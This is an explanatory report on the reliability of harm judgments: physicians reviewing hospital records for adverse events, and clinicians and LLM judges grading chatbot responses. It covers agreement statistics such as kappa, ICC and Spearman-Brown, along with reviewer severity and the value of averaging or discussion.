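# The reliability of rubric-based harm judgments when expert reviewers disagree

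## What does it mean for a judgment of harm to be reliable?

A judgment of harm is a reader's decision that a document shows an injury to someone, or the risk of one. It is reliable to the extent that a second reader, or the same reader on another day, would make the same judgment. In hospitals the document is a patient's record, and the reader is usually a physician or nurse reviewing a past admission to decide whether the care caused injury. Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991), in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, used such readings to estimate how often hospitals in New York State injured their patients, in what became known as the Harvard Medical Practice Study. In AI development the document is a chatbot's response, and the reader is a clinician or another language model. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*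 (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to people in serious mental distress. In both settings a rubric, a written set of criteria or scale descriptions, usually guides the reader, but experts who read the same document still reach different verdicts.

### The steps inside the judgment

Judging harm involves several decisions, which the Harvard physicians made in order. They first looked for an injury that had prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. They then scored, on a six-point scale, their confidence that medical management and not the disease had caused the injury. An average score of 4 or more made it an adverse event. Finally, they judged whether the care was negligent, meaning that it fell below the standard expected of physicians in their community. In many later studies, reviewers judge preventability, which is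 whether better care would have avoided the injury.

These decisions can have different answers in the same case. One patient in the study had a stroke during angiography, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels, which the staff had good reason to perform and performed properly. That was an adverse event without negligence. Another patient reported severe pain after an abortion in which the physicians had unknowingly perforated her uterus, and they discharged her without an evaluation. That was an adverse event with negligence. A man with rectal bleeding received only a limited examination and reassurance, and 22 months later he was found to have colon cancer that had spread to his liver. This harm came from an omission, and methods of record review differ on whether omissions count. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting guideline by Griffey,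 Adler and colleagues (2026), lists several more choices that change the result. Some studies require that care caused the injury, while others accept that it contributed. Some judge preventability under ideal conditions and others in the circumstances the staff faced. So two reviewers who seem to disagree about harm may be answering different questions. Reviewers who agree on one step may also disagree on the next. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a Dutch study, found that reviewers' detection of adverse events was reproducible but their assessment of preventability was not.

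Each step has a counterpart in the grading of an AI response.

| Step | Patient record | Chatbot response |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Did the patient suffer an injury? | Could the response injure the user? |
| Causation | Did the care cause it, or the illness? | Would the user be worse off with this response than without it? |
| Preventability | Would better care have avoided it? | Was a safer response available? |
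| Negligence | Did the care fall below the accepted standard? | Does the response break the written policy or criteria? |

The match is loosest in the first row because a record reviewer starts from something that happened, whereas someone grading a response usually has to predict what would happen. Predictions and outcomes can differ widely. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of an AI decision-support system in sixteen Kenyan clinics, where 7.8% of encounters produced an actively harmful recommendation. Clinicians followed the harmful advice, fully or in part, in 59% of those cases, yet follow-up found no resulting adverse outcome for any patient. The rate of harmful responses is therefore a different quantity from the rate of injuries, although the lack of adverse outcomes doesn't make the recommendations safe.

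Judging whether a chatbot's response caused harm requires comparing it with an alternative, and the natural alternative is no response. The benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) has physicians annotate possible clinical actions for benefit and harm, and it includes a "do nothing" option to quantify the harm of inaction. Much automated grading skips this comparison and checks only whether a response breaks a rule. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models check whether a response contains anything the company's policy disallows. The resulting violation rate, the share of responses labelled as failing, is therefore closer to a count of substandard care than to a count of adverse events.

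### How much the criteria decide in advance

Reviewers can receive more or less instruction. Griffey and colleagues define implicit review as comparing a case with the reviewer's own knowledge, opinions and beliefs. Structured implicit review keeps this personal standard but directs the reviewer's attention to specific issues. For *What's in a Number*, 11 clinicians judged 252 transfers from nursing homes to emergency departments and hospitals. They all used a form to review the same clinical facts in sequence before giving their own overall opinion on whether the transfer was appropriate.

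Explicit review fixes the criteria beforehand. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes/no questions about chatbot responses to users with psychosis. The questions include whether the response validates the user's delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help, and each comes with a clinical reason for treating that behaviour as harmful. The people who wrote the questions have therefore already made much of the judgment, though the grader must still decide whether a given sentence "embellishes" a delusion.

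An LLM judge is a large language model that does this grading. Reese and colleagues used explicit review. They gave each judge its instructions, one criterion, one user message and one response, and required a yes or no with an explanation. Asking a model only whether a response was safe would be closer to implicit review, with the model relying on its training as a physician relies on experience. The clinicians who worked with OpenAI labelled whole responses desirable or undesirable. OpenAI also had detailed written guides to ideal and undesired behaviour, but an overall verdict is closer to structured implicit review than to a checklist.

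### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Its weakness is that graders who rarely find harm will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each grader flagged items at random but at the same overall rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for anything lower.

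Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 records and each flags 100 as harmful, but only 50 of those are the same records. They agree on those 50 and on the 850 that neither flagged, which is 90% of the records. If each had flagged 10% of the records at random, both would flag a record 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

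Now hold the agreement at 90% and change only how common the flags are:

| Records each reviewer flags | Records both flag | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Share of one reviewer's flags that the other shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 100 | 50 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 | 50% |
| 60 | 10 | 90% | 89% | 0.11 | 17% |

The same thing happens in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz et al., 2026) describes two veterinary examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to judge whether the dogs were fit to breed. They agreed on 53 of the 60 (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because almost every eye passed. When the researchers rearranged the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. In the Harvard study, physicians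 agreed more often about negligence (93%) than about adverse events (89%), yet kappa was 0.24 for negligence, which was rarer, and 0.61 for adverse events. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a check in which one rater said yes to all 100 items and the other to 98, which gave 98% agreement and a kappa of zero.

Some statisticians treat kappa's dependence on the rate of harm as a defect and adjust for it. One adjusted version is twice the observed agreement minus one, which would give 0.80 for every row of the table above. Kowalska and colleagues present it as an aid to reading kappa, not a replacement. For judgments of harm, the unadjusted kappa should get more weight because the flagged records are the ones that matter, and in the bottom row the other reviewer disagrees with five in six of one reviewer's flags. Nobody should compare kappas from datasets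 with very different rates of harm as though the differences came only from the graders. Developers often test chatbots on conversations chosen to provoke bad responses. All else being equal, the same graders would have a lower kappa on ordinary traffic, where bad responses are rare.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies it to scores from 1 to 5. Unlike basic kappa, alpha works with any number of graders and with missing ratings, and it can count a one-point gap as milder than a four-point gap. With two graders and a yes/no verdict, it is close to kappa.

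For scores, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of variation that comes from real differences between the items. Researchers have to choose whether a constant gap between reviewers counts as error. Suppose one reviewer scores three records 1, 3 and 5, and a stricter colleague scores them 2, 4 and 6. The ICC for consistency is 1, because both sets of scores have the same spacing, but the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.89. If the records are more alike, so that the scores are 2, 3 and 4 against 3, 4 and 5, the ICC for absolute agreement drops to 0.67, although the reviewers still differ by exactly one point. The coefficient therefore depends on the spread of the items as well as on the people scoring them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a simulation in which a related reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68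 for a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72%, depending on how much the responses varied.

The labels for these numbers are conventions. On the scale that Reese and colleagues use, a kappa of 0.44 is "moderate". *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study of pharmacists' work in German hospitals, labels any alpha below 0.67 "poor" and an ICC between 0.40 and 0.59 "fair". The same verdicts from the two reviewers of the 1,000 records could therefore be called "moderate" or "poor", depending on the convention. OpenAI describes the reliability of its clinicians as "fair", with agreement of 71–77%. The percentage is more informative than the label, but readers also need the rate of undesirable responses to interpret it.

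### Agreeing and being wrong

A judgment is valid if the grading measures what it is meant to measure. A reliable judgment can still be invalid. For example, a judge that always chose the first of two answers would be perfectly repeatable but useless for telling which was better. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested LLM judges that had to pick the better of two answers. Two of the judges repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly, with a test-retest reliability above 0.95, but also favoured answers because of their position.

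Agreement between different judges is limited evidence of reliability, since they can share a mistake. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges scored legal reasoning and agreed with one another far more than the three human annotators did, but the LLMs' shared scoring pattern differed from the humans'. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured stability and responsiveness separately. Their judges scored 0.945 for holding steady when only irrelevant features of a text changed, and 0.319 for responding when the substance changed.

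Published standards conflict over what to tell someone with a delusion. Under one of the seven criteria that Reese and colleagues wrote, a response fails if it challenges or questions the delusion, on the grounds that this may drive the user to look for further justification. In an example that OpenAI published as desired behaviour, the reply to a frightened user says that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts. One team of graders could apply the first standard and another the second, each with a kappa of 1, and reach opposite verdicts on that reply. No agreement statistic could settle which team was right. That would take evidence from outside the grading, ideally about what happens to users. Medical researchers sometimes have a partial substitute for such evidence. *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care* compared reviewers' scores for 178 children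 in emergency departments with the incidence of medication errors, and found an association.

The AI literature blurs the distinction between reliability and validity. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) treats the reliability of an LLM judge as its alignment with human annotations. That is closer to a test of validity, and it is a good test only to the extent that the human annotations are correct.

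### Random and steady disagreement

Disagreements also differ in their pattern, which a single coefficient can hide. Two reviewers might rank the 1,000 records identically from worst to best, but the lenient one flags the worst 50 and the strict one flags the worst 100. They agree on 95% of the records, and kappa is 0.64. Two other reviewers might share the same standard but apply it erratically, each flagging 75 records, with 50 in common. They also agree on 95% of the records, and kappa is still 0.64.

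In the first pair, all 50 disagreements run the same way, so the reported rate of harm is 5% or 10% depending on the reviewer. This is a difference in reviewer severity, a steady tendency to be stricter or more lenient than other graders. In the second pair, the disagreements run equally in both directions, so they affect the verdicts on individual records but not the overall rate. Both reviewers report 7.5%, though that rate may still be wrong. Counting the disagreements in each direction distinguishes the two pairs. For the dogs' left eyes, six of the seven disagreements ran one way, which hints at a difference in standards, but seven cases are too few to establish it.

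The distinction is especially important for LLM judges because developers can remove most of the randomness in their verdicts, but a consistent bias remains. Earlier studies cited by Norman and colleagues found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time when the sampling temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, was zero, and as little as 70% of the time when it was one. Zhu tested how well Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether short science answers, constructed for the test, contained the required points. It marked 10.4% of the missing points as present and 0.1% of the present points as missing, so almost all its mistakes were lenient.

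A judge's consistent bias does the least damage to a comparison when it affects both sides equally, but it may not affect them equally. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an attempt to count falsehoods that AI agents asserted. The judge flagged any incompatible statement, including an agent's report that a teammate had made an error. These mistaken flags were correlated with the treatment under study, so they biased the comparison instead of adding noise to it. The same problem appeared when the researchers scored the labels of three capable judges in the original way.

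## How often do physicians agree that care caused harm?

Most of the evidence comes from studies that tested or adapted the method of the Harvard Medical Practice Study. For that study, Brennan and colleagues randomly sampled 31,429 records from 51 hospitals to represent the 2.7 million patients discharged from New York hospitals in 1984. Nurses and medical-records analysts first screened the records for criteria that might point to an injury. About a quarter met at least one criterion, and two physicians independently reviewed each of these. When the two disagreed about whether an adverse event had occurred, a supervising physician reviewed the record separately and made the final decision. The published estimate that adverse events occurred in 3.7% of hospital stays is based on 30,121 records, of which physicians read 7,743.

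Because of the screening, the figures for physicians' agreement cover only records that contained a warning sign. Percent agreement across all the records would be higher, since physicians would have had little to dispute in the rest. When supervisors re-screened 1% of the records, they found that the first screeners had missed some that met the criteria, catching 89% of them.

To test the physicians, a second team re-reviewed the 318 flagged records from two of the hospitals. The first review had found adverse events in 48 records and the second in 56, but only 35 records were on both lists. The kappa of 0.61 comes from this comparison, and most of the 89% agreement comes from the 249 records in which neither review found an adverse event. Brennan and colleagues acknowledged that two teams were a limited basis for the test. Their 1989 pilot had involved many sets of physicians and perhaps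 gave a better idea of how much physicians vary. *Measurement of patient safety*, a systematic review by Hanskamp-Sebregts, Zegers and colleagues (2016), gives the pilot's kappa for adverse events as between 0.40 and 0.57.

Comparing teams also hides differences between individuals. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (Localio, Weaver and colleagues, 1996) examined 7,533 pairs of structured implicit reviews by 127 physicians, who worked independently on records from 51 New York facilities. Both physicians found an adverse event in 757 pairs (10%), and they disagreed extremely about whether one had occurred in 971 pairs (12.9%). Extreme disagreement was more common than a shared finding of harm, even without counting milder disagreements. In the two-team test, disagreements of any size (34) were about as common as shared findings of harm (35).

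Some physicians also found evidence of adverse events more often than others. The share of records in which a physician saw at least slight evidence of one ranged from 9.9% to 43.7%, after adjustment for the records each had received. Chance explains some of that range, since the physicians averaged only about 119 reviews each, but it doesn't explain all of it (P < 0.001). The Harvard researchers required stronger evidence to count an adverse event, so the range doesn't show how much the physicians' final counts would have differed.

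Thomas, Lipsitz and Studdert (2002) tested the method outside New York by obtaining three independent reviews of 500 records from 1992 hospital stays in Utah and Colorado. Kappa for adverse events was 0.40 to 0.41 across the three comparisons, with confidence intervals from 0.30 to 0.51. Because the values were so similar, one unusual set of reviewers is unlikely to explain the low agreement. The result drew attention because the US Institute of Medicine had used data from such reviews to estimate national deaths from medical error.

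### The trigger tool and the size of the team

The main alternative to the Harvard method is the Global Trigger Tool, popularised by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit. Nurses or pharmacists, usually two per record, search for about 50 triggers, which are clues that harm may have occurred. *Development and evaluation of a German Paediatric Trigger Tool (PAED-TT-GER)* (Peters, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a German version for children, whose triggers include a raised temperature, an abnormal wound and an unplanned diagnostic procedure. The reviewers investigate what caused each trigger they find, spending no more than 20 minutes per record, and a physician confirms or dismisses any harm they identify.

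The tool also defines harm more broadly. It counts an injury that required extra monitoring or treatment, whereas the Harvard method requires a longer hospital stay, disability or death. Both methods still rely on the reviewer's judgment. A trigger shows the reviewer where to look, as the form does in a structured implicit review.

Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues pooled 24 studies and found a kappa of 0.65 for the trigger tool (0.34 to 0.89 in individual studies) and 0.55 for the Harvard method (0.40 to 0.80). The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for how common adverse events were. Agreement was more clearly related to the number of reviewers, with a pooled kappa of 0.80 in studies with up to five reviewers, 0.52 in those with six to twenty, and 0.54 in those with more. No trigger-tool study used more than 20 reviewers, while one study of the Harvard method used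 127, so smaller teams may account for some of the trigger tool's higher kappa.

High agreement in a small team may only show that its members have learned to read records the same way. In *Automated Fall Detection Algorithm With Global Trigger Tool*, two nurses and a physician reviewed records after the nurses had practised on 15 charts and discussed five of them with the physician. Kappa for the number of adverse events was 0.96 between the nurses and 0.98 between the nurses and the physician. In another study, experienced teams applied the trigger tool to the same records, and kappa between teams was 0.45.

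Two Dutch studies allow a similar comparison of committees' agreement with themselves and with each other. At Maastricht's university hospital, nurses screen the records of patients who have died, a specialist in the relevant field studies each flagged record and presents it to the committee, and the committee decides jointly. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, the committee re-reviewed 50 of its old cases without access to its earlier verdicts. It found 25 adverse events the first time and 28 the second, with 22 in common (kappa 0.64). In the later study, two university hospitals exchanged records and each committee reviewed 40 cases that the other had already judged, and kappa was lower, at 0.47. The committees used the same procedure, but one tried to detect every adverse event while the other concentrated on severe and preventable ones.

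More recent studies report similar levels of agreement, though often from very small tests. *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico* reports a kappa of 0.59 for the trigger tool, based on 35 of about 3,500 records. With so few records, an approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.3 to 0.9. The reviewers later reached consensus on all 35, but agreement after discussion doesn't show they would agree independently on the next record.

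A Dutch national study, *Adverse events at the end of life of hospital patients*, reports positive agreement instead of kappa. This is the percentage of all findings of harm, counted separately for each reviewer, that the other reviewer shared. It was 63.0% for adverse events. The same calculation for the two New York teams gives 67%, from 70 shared findings (35 by each team) out of 104. In both studies, about a third of the findings of harm were made by only one side.

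Some reliability figures measure agreement about something other than harm. Peters and colleagues had a nurse and a physician review 27 records with the German children's tool, and report an ICC of 0.794, which they call good, for the number of triggers per record. Only 60.4% of the triggers were identical, and one reviewer recorded an average of 2.4 per record while the other recorded 1.7. The ICC also describes the average of the two reviewers' counts. The equivalent for one reviewer is about 0.66, and a single physician did the first reading of the 200 records in the main study. Griffey and colleagues ask researchers to report reliability separately for harm and for preventability, which would make it easier to notice when a figure measures something else.

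### From harm to preventability and fault

Reviewers usually agree less about whether harm was preventable or someone was at fault than about whether care caused it, though the size of the difference varies a good deal.

| Comparison | Kappa for an adverse event | Kappa for the further question | Further question |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, two teams | 0.61 | 0.24 | Negligence |
| Utah and Colorado, three reviews | 0.40–0.41 | 0.19–0.23 | Negligence |
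| Maastricht, same committee twice | 0.64 | 0.32 | Preventability |
| Two Dutch hospitals, exchanged records | 0.47 | 0.39 | Preventability |
| Pooled studies of the Harvard method | 0.55 | 0.48 | Negligence or preventability |

The New York figures make negligence look harder to judge than it is. One review found negligence in 13 of the 318 records and the other in 16, with four in common. Kappa tends to be low when a finding is that rare. Disagreement about harm also reduced agreement about negligence, because a team that found no adverse event in a record could not find a negligent one. Kappa rose to 0.49 when Brennan and colleagues counted any evidence of negligence, rather than requiring reviewers to think it more likely than not. When they used the full range of confidence scores, the ICC was 0.41. Physicians therefore agreed more about whether there was some reason for concern than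 about whether the care was negligent.

Neither problem explains the drop in Maastricht. The researchers compared preventability verdicts only for the 23 cases in which the committee had found an adverse event both times, so disagreement about harm could not carry over. Preventable events were also common, with the committee finding 17 in the first round and 11 in the second. It gave the same verdict both times in 15 cases (65%), for a kappa of 0.32. This is better evidence than the New York comparison that preventability is harder to judge, but the sample is very small, and the confidence interval for kappa runs from 0 to 0.65.

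In seven of the committee's eight disagreements, it first called the event preventable and later decided that it was not. This suggests that the committee's standard shifted, although the numbers are too small to rule out chance. The choice of presenter may also have affected agreement on preventability. Kappa was 0.64 when the same doctor presented the case in both rounds and 0.03 when a different doctor did. For the presence of an adverse event, the presenter made almost no difference (0.61 and 0.66).

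The article gives 57% agreement on preventability for cases with the same presenter, but that can't be right, because the kappa it reports for those cases is higher, and kappa can't exceed percent agreement. Its other figures imply that reviewers agreed on 10 of 12 cases with the same presenter and 5 of 11 with a different one. That difference is large, but it would shrink considerably if two or three verdicts had gone the other way.

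When the two Dutch hospitals exchanged records, the drop was much smaller, from 0.47 to 0.39, and could easily be due to chance. The committees also judged whether each adverse event had contributed to the patient's death. They agreed in 65% of cases, but kappa was −0.109, slightly worse than chance. Most verdicts were the same, which lowers kappa, and the adjusted version was 0.29. In the Maastricht re-review, the committee thought that 21 of 22 events might have contributed to death the first time and all 22 the second time, so the answers varied too little to show much about reliability.

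The pooled studies also show a modest drop in kappa, from 0.55 for adverse events to 0.48 for preventability, while percent agreement barely changed (83% and 81%). The larger difference is in the range of kappas, which was 0.40 to 0.80 for adverse events and 0.19 to 0.76 for preventability. Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues included negligence results in the preventability category, and two of its lowest kappas are the negligence results from New York and from Utah and Colorado. The Canadian Adverse Events Study reversed the usual order, with a kappa of at least 0.69 for preventability and no more than 0.57 for adverse events. The kappa for preventability in one study is therefore a poor predictor of the kappa in another.

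Differing definitions probably explain part of the spread. Peters and colleagues counted harm as preventable only if someone had failed to follow accepted practice, a standard close to negligence, and they classified 7 of 45 adverse events (16%) as preventable. The Maastricht committee asked whether, in retrospect, certain measures could have prevented the event, and its researchers blame the lack of a clearer definition for the poor agreement. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* cites studies in which the preventable share of adverse events ranged from 6% to 83%. The Global Trigger Tool originally left out preventability, on the grounds that future innovations may prevent events that nobody can prevent today. It therefore avoided one of the questions on which reviewers agree least consistently.

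Reviewers sometimes agree that care was poor but disagree about whether it caused harm. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners agreed with one another in 92.9% of 3,447 cases about whether avoidable harm had occurred, but kappa was only 0.12. They agreed with the research team in 69.0% of 335 cases, with a kappa of 0.37. The practitioners often reported harm where the research team saw substandard care that had not harmed the patient.

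*Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* reports that independent adjudicators and trial-site investigators agreed less on whether treatment caused harm than on how to classify the harm. In one trial they agreed on the broad cause of death with a kappa of 0.79, and in another they agreed on whether a patient had suffered major bleeding with a kappa of 0.74. In a third trial they rated whether the treatment was responsible for a serious adverse event, on a five-step scale from "definitely" to "definitely not". They agreed only 54% of the time, with a weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less, of 0.31. The scales and patients differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that agreement can fall before anyone asks about preventability, since finding an adverse event already requires a judgment about cause.

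### Wound infections and missed diagnoses

The kind of event also affects agreement. Localio and colleagues found the highest agreement for wound infections and the lowest for adverse events that reviewers attributed to a failure to diagnose or treat. This is probably because a wound infection after surgery leaves direct evidence in the record, and the operation is an obvious cause. For a missed diagnosis, the reviewer has to decide what the physician should have suspected, when a test would have revealed it, and whether earlier treatment would have changed the outcome. In the Harvard case of the man with colon cancer, the reviewers judged that proper diagnosis "might have discovered the cancer when it was still curable", and they attributed the advanced disease to substandard care. Another physician could accept the same facts and still doubt that the delay caused the harm.

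Narrower definitions may improve agreement for the same reason. *Incidence and Severity of Nurse‐Sensitive Adverse Events in Older Adults* covers only harms linked to nursing care and used predefined criteria. Two reviewers agreed on 25 of 27 records, with a kappa of 0.81. The narrow focus may not fully explain this result, because the sample was tiny and both reviewers were authors of the study. But the range of events a study includes can change its kappa even if the reviewers' skill stays the same. A study of surgical wounds would probably report better agreement than a study of delayed diagnoses, and its kappa would be weak evidence of how reliably the same physicians could judge an omission.

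## Why do reviewers disagree, and do more reviewers help?

Some of the disagreement comes from the cases, as with missed diagnoses, and some from the reviewers. Researchers can estimate each share if several reviewers read the same records and each reviewer reads many records. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) did this for patients who had died in hospital, in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*. In the UK, 22 consultants reviewed the deaths of 191 patients over 65 with respiratory complaints, with an average of 3.4 reviews per death. In the US, 13 physicians reviewed 111 deaths at seven Veterans Affairs hospitals. All the reviewers were trained and used a structured implicit review form. They then judged whether each death was preventable, first on a five-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely not" and then as a likelihood from 0 to 100.

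The analysis treats each score as a sum:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + c_i + s_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the score reviewer $j$ gives case $i$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. $c_i$ is how far from $\mu$ the average reviewer would place case $i$, $s_j$ is reviewer $j$'s severity, and $e_{ij}$ is the residual, the part the other terms don't explain. Since the terms vary independently, their variances add up to the total variance.

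| Source of variation | UK, five-point | US, five-point | UK, 0–100 | US, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 27% | 23% | 27% | 22% |
| Reviewer severity | 14% | 17% | 9% | 7% |
| Residual | 58% | 60% | 64% | 71% |

The first row gives the reliability of a single review. Only about a quarter of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the deaths, and a finer scale doesn't help. Correcting every UK reviewer's scores for strictness (severity) would raise reliability on the five-point scale only from 0.27 to about 0.32, because the residual variation would remain. This estimate is rough because the confidence interval for severity's share of the UK variation runs from 5% to 34%.

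Reliability was also lower because the answers varied little, with about three-quarters in both countries being "probably not" or "definitely not". *Peer review of the quality of care* reports the same problem in judgments of how clinicians managed their patients, none of which had a reliability above 0.40. Its reviewers could not tell the cases apart well and had individual biases, and physicians differed systematically from nurse practitioners.

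Differences in reviewers' strictness can matter much more when the reviewers have never worked together. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) recruited 30 physicians from different American and Canadian institutions and had each rate the same 319 poor outcomes after hospital discharge. The most lenient physician called 22 of them adverse events (7%) and the strictest called 218 (68%), so those two disagreed on at least 196 cases. Kappa between pairs of physicians ranged from −0.07 to 0.62, with a median of 0.26. All 30 physicians agreed on only seven outcomes, none of which they judged to be adverse events.

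### Inconsistency or a settled opinion?

The residual is the largest share of the variation and the hardest to interpret. Part of it is inconsistency, since a reviewer might score the same record differently next month. The rest is settled opinion about particular cases. For example, a surgeon who is lenient in general may be harsh about delayed operations and consistently score those records worse than expected. If each reviewer reads each record only once, inconsistency and settled opinion look identical in the data.

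Having the same reviewer read each record twice would separate settled opinions from inconsistency, because the reviewer would repeat a settled opinion but usually not an inconsistency. Suppose the UK reviewers had done this and the correlation between their two sets of scores was 0.60. The case and the reviewer's severity would account for 0.41 of the total variation, settled opinions about particular cases for another 0.19, and inconsistency for the remaining 0.40 or so. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues had no repeat readings, so nobody knows the real split. The split matters because inconsistency is an error, whereas a settled opinion may be one side of a reasonable dispute about good care.

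Few studies have reviewers rate the same items twice, but those that do suggest that stable differences between reviewers and inconsistency within each reviewer both contribute substantially to disagreement. In *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, 61 pharmacists repeated their ratings of clinical relevance after 14 days. Their agreement with their own earlier ratings had an ICC of 0.74, while agreement between pharmacists, measured by alpha, stayed below 0.67. The two statistics aren't identical, but the pattern fits reviewers who hold stable but different views. Inconsistency was more obvious in *Quality assessment of expert answers to lay questions about cystic fibrosis*, where experts graded about 25 answers twice. Individual experts gave the same grade both times for 48% to 76% of the answers.

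### What averaging can fix

In the cystic fibrosis project, the grade based on the group's average was the same both times for 84% of the answers, better than any individual managed. The reason is that independent errors partly cancel. If $k$ reviewers score a case separately, the variation between cases stays the same in the average, while the variation from severity and the residual shrinks to $1/k$ of its size. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the resulting reliability:

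$$R_k = \frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r}$$

where $r$ is the reliability of one review. For $r = 0.25$ and twelve reviewers, $R_{12}$ is (12 × 0.25) / (1 + 11 × 0.25), which is 3 / 3.75, or 0.80. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues therefore conclude that a decision about whether one particular death was preventable needs about twelve independent reviews to reach a reliability of 0.8. The first few reviewers help the most.

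| Independent reviewers | Reliability if one review has 0.25 | Reliability if one review has 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 27 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The number of reviewers required depends heavily on how reliable a single review is. The UK estimate of 0.27 implies 11 reviewers, with a range of about 6 to 17 across its confidence interval, and the US estimate of 0.23 implies 14. Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, state that high reliability takes five or more reviewers per record. Their reviewers had a kappa of 0.45 for avoidable deaths, and if kappa stands in for the reliability of one review, the formula gives 0.80 for five reviewers, which is consistent with their statement. They judged even five to be infeasible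 for their 3,400 deaths. Estimating a hospital's overall rate takes fewer reviews per case, because errors also average out across cases.

The formula assumes that different people review each record separately. If one physician reviewed a record twelve times, averaging the ratings would reduce the effect of the physician's inconsistency, but not of their severity or settled opinions. Running one LLM judge twelve times has the same limitation.

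A reliability of 0.8 from twelve separate people means only that their average would correlate at about 0.8 with the average of another twelve from the same pool. If every physician in the pool overestimates what treatment could have achieved, the average of a thousand of them will also be too high. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found little evidence that reviewers' estimates do more than rank deaths from less to more preventable, and they argue strongly against using the estimates to count casualties.

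Averaging also cannot settle a dispute over the standard. Suppose six reviewers put the chance of preventing a death at 10% and six put it at 90%, because they disagree about whether a ward should have had a specialist available at night. The average is 50%, the same as if all twelve had been unsure and said 50%. Adding more reviewers would measure the split more precisely, but people would still have to decide what to expect of the ward. Kappas between pairs of the 30 physicians clustered around two values, 0.20 and 0.45, which hints at such a split. Forster and colleagues think this reflects distinct groups of reviewers, those who agree and those who don't. They also suggest that a yes/no question may be the wrong one to ask, because care often contributes to a bad outcome by degrees.

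Their calculation of how many reviewers are enough illustrates the difficulty. With no independent record of the truth, they used latent class analysis, which finds the division of cases into adverse events and other outcomes that best explains the reviewers' votes. The version that assumed all reviewers were equally accurate put 47.6% of the cases in the adverse-event group. It estimated that a reviewer flags 64% of true adverse events (sensitivity) and does not flag 83% of the other cases (specificity). On those figures, the probability that a case is truly an adverse event is about 77% if a single reviewer flags it, 93% if two reviewers both flag it, and 98% if three reviewers all flag it. Three reviewers would therefore be enough for 95% certainty, provided they were unanimous.

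With 30 reviewers, 14 votes for an adverse event are enough for more than 99% certainty under the model, even though the other 16 reviewers disagree. A true adverse event would get about 19 votes on average and anything else about 5, and 14 is much closer to 19. But the model assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, and it estimates the truth only from their votes. If nearly all of them overlooked some kind of harm, the few who noticed it would appear inaccurate.

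Forster and colleagues also propose testing physicians on a training set and selecting those who are accurate on it. That would probably raise agreement, but it would also remove reviewers with a minority view, whether or not they were right. Forster and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported higher agreement mainly because their reviewers were similar to one another.

### Discussion and consensus

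Hospitals rarely have twelve physicians to spare for one record, so they often ask two to discuss their differences. Discussion should help if one of them overlooked a test result or misunderstood the question. Hofer and colleagues tested this in a 2000 study, which *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* compares with its own results. Thirteen physicians made 741 reviews of 95 records from patients with severe laboratory abnormalities, such as kidney failure or a dangerous potassium level. They scored the records independently, then discussed them in pairs and scored them again.

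| Judgment | Within a pair, before | Within a pair, after | Across pairs, before | Across pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did medical care cause the abnormality? | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| How good was the care overall? | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

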